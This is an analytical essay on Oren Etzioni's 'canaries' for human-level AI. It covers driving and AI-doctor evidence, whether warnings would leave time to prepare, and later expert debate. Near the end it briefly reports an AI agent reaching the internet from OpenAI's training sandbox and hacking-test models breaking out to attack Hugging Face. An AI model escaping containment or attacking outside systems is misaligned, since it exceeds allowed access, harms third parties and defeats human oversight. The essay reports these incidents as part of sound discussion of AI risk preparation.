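On the loose reading, the warning sign for driving has appeared, probably by 2025, when Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers reached 56.7 million miles. But Etzioni said in advance that limited self-driving cars with fewer accidents would not be enough, so this reading is more lenient than his own standard. On the strict reading, the sign has not appeared, because the cars still make mistakes in situations that people usually handle and do not drive everywhere that people do.

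### The AI doctor

Etzioni's AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and cope with unforeseen circumstances. It would not need to convince patients that it was human.

Google has tested the interview most directly with AMIE, a language model it trained for medical conversations, partly through practice on simulated patients. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text message, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist doctors who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26.

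The text format probably helped AMIE, since doctors are used to seeing and hearing their patients. Actors also work from a script, whereas real patients may forget things or have several problems at once. Google's researchers addressed some of these limitations in a second simulated study, which followed cases over several visits. AMIE's plans for managing the illness were at least as good as those of 21 primary care doctors.

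In 2026 Google reported a trial with real patients at an American teaching hospital. A hundred adults described their symptoms to AMIE by text, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A person watched every conversation and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions had included it in 75%.

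Reviewers who did not know whose work they were reading rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as the doctors', though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The trial was small and had no control group of patients who did not use AMIE. Every patient also saw a doctor afterwards, so the trial shows that AMIE can do the first part of a consultation well, but not that it could safely have replaced the appointment.

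In 2025, Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or program began with a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with an estimated price, until ready to give a diagnosis. A separate language model held the case file and released only the information requested.

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator had a language model play five doctors on a panel, including one who listed likely diseases, one who looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and one who monitored costs. The most accurate version, which used OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly. A cheaper version diagnosed 80% correctly, with tests and visits costing about $2,400 per case. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20% on a subset of the cases, at nearly $3,000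 per case.

But Microsoft did not let the doctors use search engines, textbooks, AI or advice from colleagues. All of them were generalists, and many of the cases were ones a generalist would send to a specialist. The study therefore compared a program imitating a panel of doctors with individual doctors working alone. The orchestrator's score is still impressive as a measure of reasoning, but the doctors' 20% greatly understates what doctors can do in a hospital.

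### Patients leave things out

A 2026 Oxford study in *Nature Medicine* shows why good reasoning may not be enough. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to go for help. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

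When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the group without chatbots. They were also no better at deciding where to go for care. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not act on a correct suggestion from the chatbot.

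All three chatbots date from 2024, so current models may do better. The result is still relevant to the canary because a large part of a doctor's work is getting the important facts from patients who do not know which facts are important. The general-purpose chatbots mostly answered the questions people asked. AMIE, which Google had trained to take a medical history, asked the questions itself and did much better. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that interviewing patients is a separate skill from medical knowledge and that AI can learn it.

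The medical warning sign has therefore appeared on the loose reading, and 2025 is a reasonable date for it. AI can interview a cooperative patient by text and produce a diagnosis and a plan about as good as a primary care doctor's. No system has shown that it can do a doctor's whole job, which the strict reading requires. AMIE cannot feel a swollen abdomen or notice a limp, and in the trial with real patients, each one went on to see someone who could.

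### Ability and permission

Both canaries are harder to judge than the dialogue canary because people cannot try out an AI doctor or a driverless lorry at home. Somebody has to allow it, insure it and take the blame if it goes wrong. An AI system may therefore be able to drive or practise medicine for years before anyone sees it do so on the streets or in clinics.

Large trucks in California, for example, kept their human drivers partly because trade unions opposed automation, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. When the state approved tests of self-driving trucks in 2026, the Californian company Aurora had been testing them in Texas since the previous year, as reported in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The change in the law did not make the trucks better at driving, so anyone who had judged the technology by California's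 roads would have underestimated it.

Medicine has even more of these barriers, because the law generally reserves diagnosis and prescribing for licensed professionals. Regulators have made exceptions mainly for narrow tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting them, but Etzioni excluded image analysis from his warning sign.

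Utah went further in January 2026, announcing a pilot that would let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system asks patients about their condition and any side effects, and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but not addictive painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covered the AI's decisions.

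Renewing a prescription is much easier than deciding what to prescribe, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that AI can practise medicine. Its restrictions also do not show what the system could do if Utah allowed more, because a cautious regulator would probably have started with something easy however capable the system was.

The law matters less to the strict verdict on driving, because California banned Waymo from its freeways after the cars had made mistakes there. The verdict on medicine is less certain. Nobody has yet let an AI system run a general practice with a nurse doing the physical examinations, so the system's limits are partly unknown. If someone tried this and it worked, it might show that the warning sign for medicine had appeared before the trial, at least for the parts of the job that don't involve physical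 work.

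## Would the warning signs leave enough time to prepare?

In 2020 Etzioni thought people could safely wait for a canary to collapse before preparing for human-level AI. Whether he was right depends mostly on the lead time between a canary's collapse and the arrival of human-level AI.

He never set out his argument in steps, but someone commenting on Aryeh Englander's forum post did, roughly like this:

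1. Human-level AI is very unlikely in the next couple of decades.
2. Canaries will collapse before it arrives.
3. After a collapse, there will be ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.
4. So AI poses no serious risk to humanity's existence.

The conclusion goes a little further than Etzioni did. His own was that nobody needs to worry yet.

Etzioni's argument depends mainly on the claim that the canaries would leave ample time to prepare. If they would, it hardly matters how far off human-level AI is, because people can prepare once they get the warning. But if the canaries leave too little time, people who start preparing only then will not finish, even if human-level AI is decades away.

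Etzioni gave no evidence that the warning signs would leave enough time to prepare, and he didn't estimate the lead time or how long the preparations would take. He described the signs as "inflection points for the field of AI", which suggests that progress would speed up after one appeared. He also rejected the Turing test as a warning sign because it would come too late. The critic who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph worried that the AI doctor would come too late as well, since a program that could do everything a doctor does would need such general abilities that human-level AI would probably be close.

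On any list of canaries, a demanding one is good evidence that human-level AI is near, but for that reason it leaves little time to prepare. People have less reason to believe an easier one, even though it may leave plenty of time.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that preparing for human-level AI takes ten years, one of Etzioni's warning signs appears in 2030, and human-level AI arrives in 2035. The sign would have given a correct warning five years ahead, but anyone who waited for it before starting to prepare would finish in 2040, five years too late. To be ready by 2035, they would have had to start by 2025.

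Waiting is safe only if the lead time is at least as long as the preparation. Nobody knows either number, and a long enough average lead time wouldn't guarantee safety. If the lead time were equally likely to be anything from zero to twenty years, it would average ten years, which is how long preparation takes in this example, but waiting would still fail half the time. The commenter who listed the steps similarly argued that if there is a real chance Etzioni was wrong about ample time, then there is a real risk, and people should start preparing before any canary collapses.

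Etzioni seems to have thought the preparation would be fairly simple. The critic called this naive, and the two writers at the World Economic Forum in 2014 had expected safety research to take several decades. Even ordinary off-switches can be slow. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from the closed computing environment where OpenAI was training it.

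Writing in early 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, the critic also compared Etzioni's argument to a case against funding the US Centers for Disease Control. By that reasoning, nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, but a local outbreak will come first, so the government can wait for the outbreak before it pays for preparations. The outbreak is a valid warning sign, but it comes too late to start training staff and building laboratories.

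The best reply is that pandemics have happened many times, so health agencies know roughly what to prepare for. Nobody has seen human-level AI, so people who prepare for it decades early may prepare for the wrong thing. That is a good reason not to build detailed defences too soon, but a weaker reason not to do research, since research is how people would find out what to prepare for. Stuart Russell has similarly argued that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately, even though they knew very little about who was on board.

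### Would people act on the warning?

Etzioni also assumed that people would recognise a warning sign when it appeared and use the time it gave them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, had already argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they would not.

Yudkowsky started with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. His explanation was that people don't want to look frightened, so each acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing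 is wrong.

In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that no development short of human-level AI itself would serve as such an alarm for AI, because experts could always argue that the latest achievement was easier than people had thought, as they did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

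Yudkowsky also thought experts were bad at seeing a breakthrough coming, even their own. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they were striking, and he accepted that many other people had said "fifty years" and been right. He argued that a technology can look equally far off to an expert whether it is two years away or fifty.

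At a conference, he once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them chose Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Etzioni later adapted for Alexa, and predicted that programs would not reach 80% or 90% in that time. The prediction seems to have been right, but only narrowly, because a program passed 90% in late 2019.

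Yudkowsky predicted that, shortly before human-level AI, heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles that dismissed the danger as a distraction from problems such as biased loan decisions. Etzioni, who was running the Allen Institute for AI, published an article much like that in 2020, with credit scoring as one of his examples. But he and others had been making similar arguments for years, so the resemblance is little evidence of how close human-level AI was.

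Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote the best reply to Yudkowsky, an essay called *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that even real fire alarms work as he described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thought that concern about a danger usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. There was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons, but people eventually acted on all of them.

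Grace's account is a more convincing description of how societies respond to danger, but it doesn't make Etzioni's plan workable. If concern builds slowly, some of the lead time will pass before most people agree that a canary has collapsed. In the example above, three years of argument would reduce the five years' notice to two.

However, Grace also suggested that an alarm can help by giving a cautious person something to point to other than their own judgement. A canary could do the same, especially if sceptics had agreed in advance what would count as its collapse. Etzioni, a well-known sceptic, usefully named his canaries in public, but he set no pass marks, which makes them harder to point to.

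### Safety work along the way

Englander noted in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that developers have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors can go into general use. A car has to stop safely in situations it can't handle, for instance, and a medical system has to call a doctor when necessary. This partly helps Etzioni's case, because some of the preparation would happen before these warning signs appeared, and the lead time would not have to cover all of it.

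Englander thought it was a separate question whether such solutions would still work for human-level AI. There are reasons to doubt that they would. A robotaxi has a small set of possible actions, and its owner can keep the fleet off roads where the cars make mistakes. A system with a person's range of abilities could do far more, and its developers could not list all its possible actions in advance.

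The warning signs have also appeared in an unhelpful order. Dialogue is the one that has most clearly appeared, and developers can build a chatbot that converses well without solving any of the safety problems of using AI in cars or hospitals.

Englander also pointed out that safety concerns, like the legal barriers in medicine, might keep a capable system out of use and so hide that one of Etzioni's warning signs had appeared.

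### Is this Pascal's wager?

Etzioni had a separate argument against preparing early. He wrote that theorists such as Bostrom want people to plan for very unlikely catastrophes as if they were inevitable, and that this is a modern form of Pascal's wager. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as if the Christian God exists, because anyone who wrongly rejects God faces an eternity in hell.

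The wager multiplies the probability of an outcome by its harm. If the harm is infinite, the expected harm is infinite for any probability above zero. Etzioni answered with what philosophers call the many-gods objection. There could also be a god who sends people to hell for every Christian act. This god is very unlikely, but the harm is again infinite, so by the same reasoning people should avoid Christian acts. Both choices have infinite expected harm, so the calculation can't show which is better.

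This is a good objection to Pascal, but the argument for preparing for AI doesn't need an infinite loss. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. A 1% chance of it means 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. When the loss is finite, the probability matters a great deal, so someone can take the first risk seriously and ignore the second.

The critic argued that the probabilities in this debate are much larger than Pascal's. People wear seatbelts and insure their houses even though a crash today or a house fire is very unlikely. The critic thought the arrival of human-level AI soon was much more likely than either event. Surveys of AI researchers, mentioned in a summary of *Beyond fire alarms*, suggest about a 5% chance of extinction. In Etzioni's 2016 survey, 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

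Etzioni could reply that insurers have records of millions of fires and crashes, whereas a probability for human-level AI is a guess. That is a reason to distrust any exact figure, but it doesn't show that the probability is tiny, as his comparison with Pascal requires.

The comparison with Pascal's wager also requires a counterpart to the imaginary god who punishes Christians, which would be some catastrophe that preparing for AI makes about as likely as the one it prevents. Safety research could conceivably do harm, for example by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. That is a reason to be careful about which research to do and publish, but Etzioni didn't argue that the harms would cancel out the benefits. His objection works only against someone who says that the probability doesn't matter at all. Englander, who had studied Pascal's wager at length, wasn't sure where to draw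 the line between small risks that deserve preparation and those that don't, and suspected that AI might be a borderline case.

### Turning the idea into a method

Etzioni chose his four canaries himself. Later in 2020, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at Cambridge, proposed a more systematic, three-step method for choosing them. Cremer and Whittlestone said Etzioni's article had inspired their use of the word "canaries".

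First, researchers ask experts from several fields what AI still can't do, and turn each answer into a milestone. Next, a group of experts draws a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. Finally, the group looks for the milestones with the most arrows leading out. These are the canaries, because many other advances may follow once AI reaches them.

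To try it out, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts, including nine in machine learning, two in cognitive psychology and one in animal cognition. The experts described what kept the methods of the time from producing AI that could match an average adult at the mental work needed for economically useful tasks. Their answers produced 34 milestones, including grammar, common sense and conscious perception.

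One of the resulting canaries was flexible memory, a system's ability to store knowledge in a form it can retrieve, reuse and update. The table shows what flexible memory was expected to make easier.

| Ability | Why flexible memory would help |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old information | The system has to find what it stored and change it |
| Learning from changing data | It has to correct stored knowledge as new data arrive |
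| Learning continually | It has to add knowledge over time and still be able to use the old |
| Acting when rewards come late | It has to remember what it did long before the reward |
| Reasoning by analogy | It has to recall earlier observations and compare them |

The other canary was the ability to represent the world in abstract, separable parts, much as algebra uses symbols. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), a second version of the work, added a third, the ability to reason about things a system can't see directly, such as somebody's intentions.

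The 2021 paper also gives an example about elections, in which researchers ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. One answer might be that voters stop chatting when they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts in language and machine learning would then work out which advances would make bots more convincing, and regulators could watch for those. This obstacle has since become much smaller, judging by the experiments in which people struggled to tell chatbots from humans.

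Driving and medicine, two of Etzioni's canaries, are mostly end products on a map like this. Success at them would show that AI had gained many underlying abilities, but few other abilities depend on being able to drive. Formulating learning problems is a better canary by this standard. It resembles two of the 34 milestones: self-directed exploration and learning, and choosing the right measure of success. A program that could do both well could help researchers reach many of the others.

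The method has serious limits. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves instead of convening a group of experts, so the canaries they found are only suggestions. They warned that a map becomes less reliable as the event it predicts becomes more abstract, and human-level AI is very abstract. Experts may also overrate the importance of their own fields. And a good map to human-level AI could help people build it sooner.

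They were more careful than Etzioni about lead time. They wrote that their approach depends on some delay between milestones, and that in some cases a canary could lead to "very rapid progress on subsequent milestones". This is a particular problem for their method because it picks out the abilities that would unlock the most progress. They suggested that later studies estimate how long each step would take, so that people could choose canaries that leave time to prepare. They also preferred to risk false alarms, since wasting some money on monitoring is better than missing a major change.

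### Etzioni's later views

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three years after the essay. In a December 2023 podcast interview with GeekWire, Etzioni said that researchers had known something like it was coming, but he didn't think any of them had anticipated "just how quickly and how dramatically" it would arrive. He was most surprised that AI had become general. Researchers used to start from scratch for each new application, he said, and now people had a single tool they could talk to about anything.

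In 2020 Etzioni described AI systems as idiots savants, each of which people had to build separately, and used this as evidence that human-level AI was far off. By 2023 he accepted that this had changed and credited the new systems with a "somewhat limited but very real intelligence". His surprise at how fast ChatGPT arrived also weakens his claim that the warning signs would leave ample time to prepare. If leading researchers did not foresee its speed of arrival, they may also be unable to say how much time a warning sign will leave.

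His main worries were still about the near future. He told GeekWire that he was "terrified" of what AI-generated misinformation might do to the 2024 US election, and that a few companies might end up controlling AI. He wanted strong regulation, better public education, and tools to trace and detect fakes. He also founded TrueMedia.org. PBS News Hour's *The potential dangers of AI tool creating realistic video* described it as an organisation that fights AI-based disinformation.

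By 2026 Etzioni was debating loss of control directly. That July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Many people called it a "warning shot", according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Etzioni discussed the incident in a New York Post video with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor whose book *Life 3.0* he had criticised at the start of the 2020 essay.

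That October, Etzioni (2026) recounted in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the breakout was rogue AI or human error. The difference may not matter much for preparation. If the cause was human error, people at a leading company had failed to contain a system they were testing for hacking, which suggests that reliable safeguards are hard to build even when nobody thinks the AI has gone rogue.

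The two men agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, and that AI systems should have only the access they need. These limits on access resemble the red lines that Etzioni had said there would be time to draw after a canary collapsed. But he does not seem to have returned to the canaries in public, or to have said whether he thinks any of them has collapsed. If the dialogue canary collapsed around 2023, then by his own argument the time to prepare began then.
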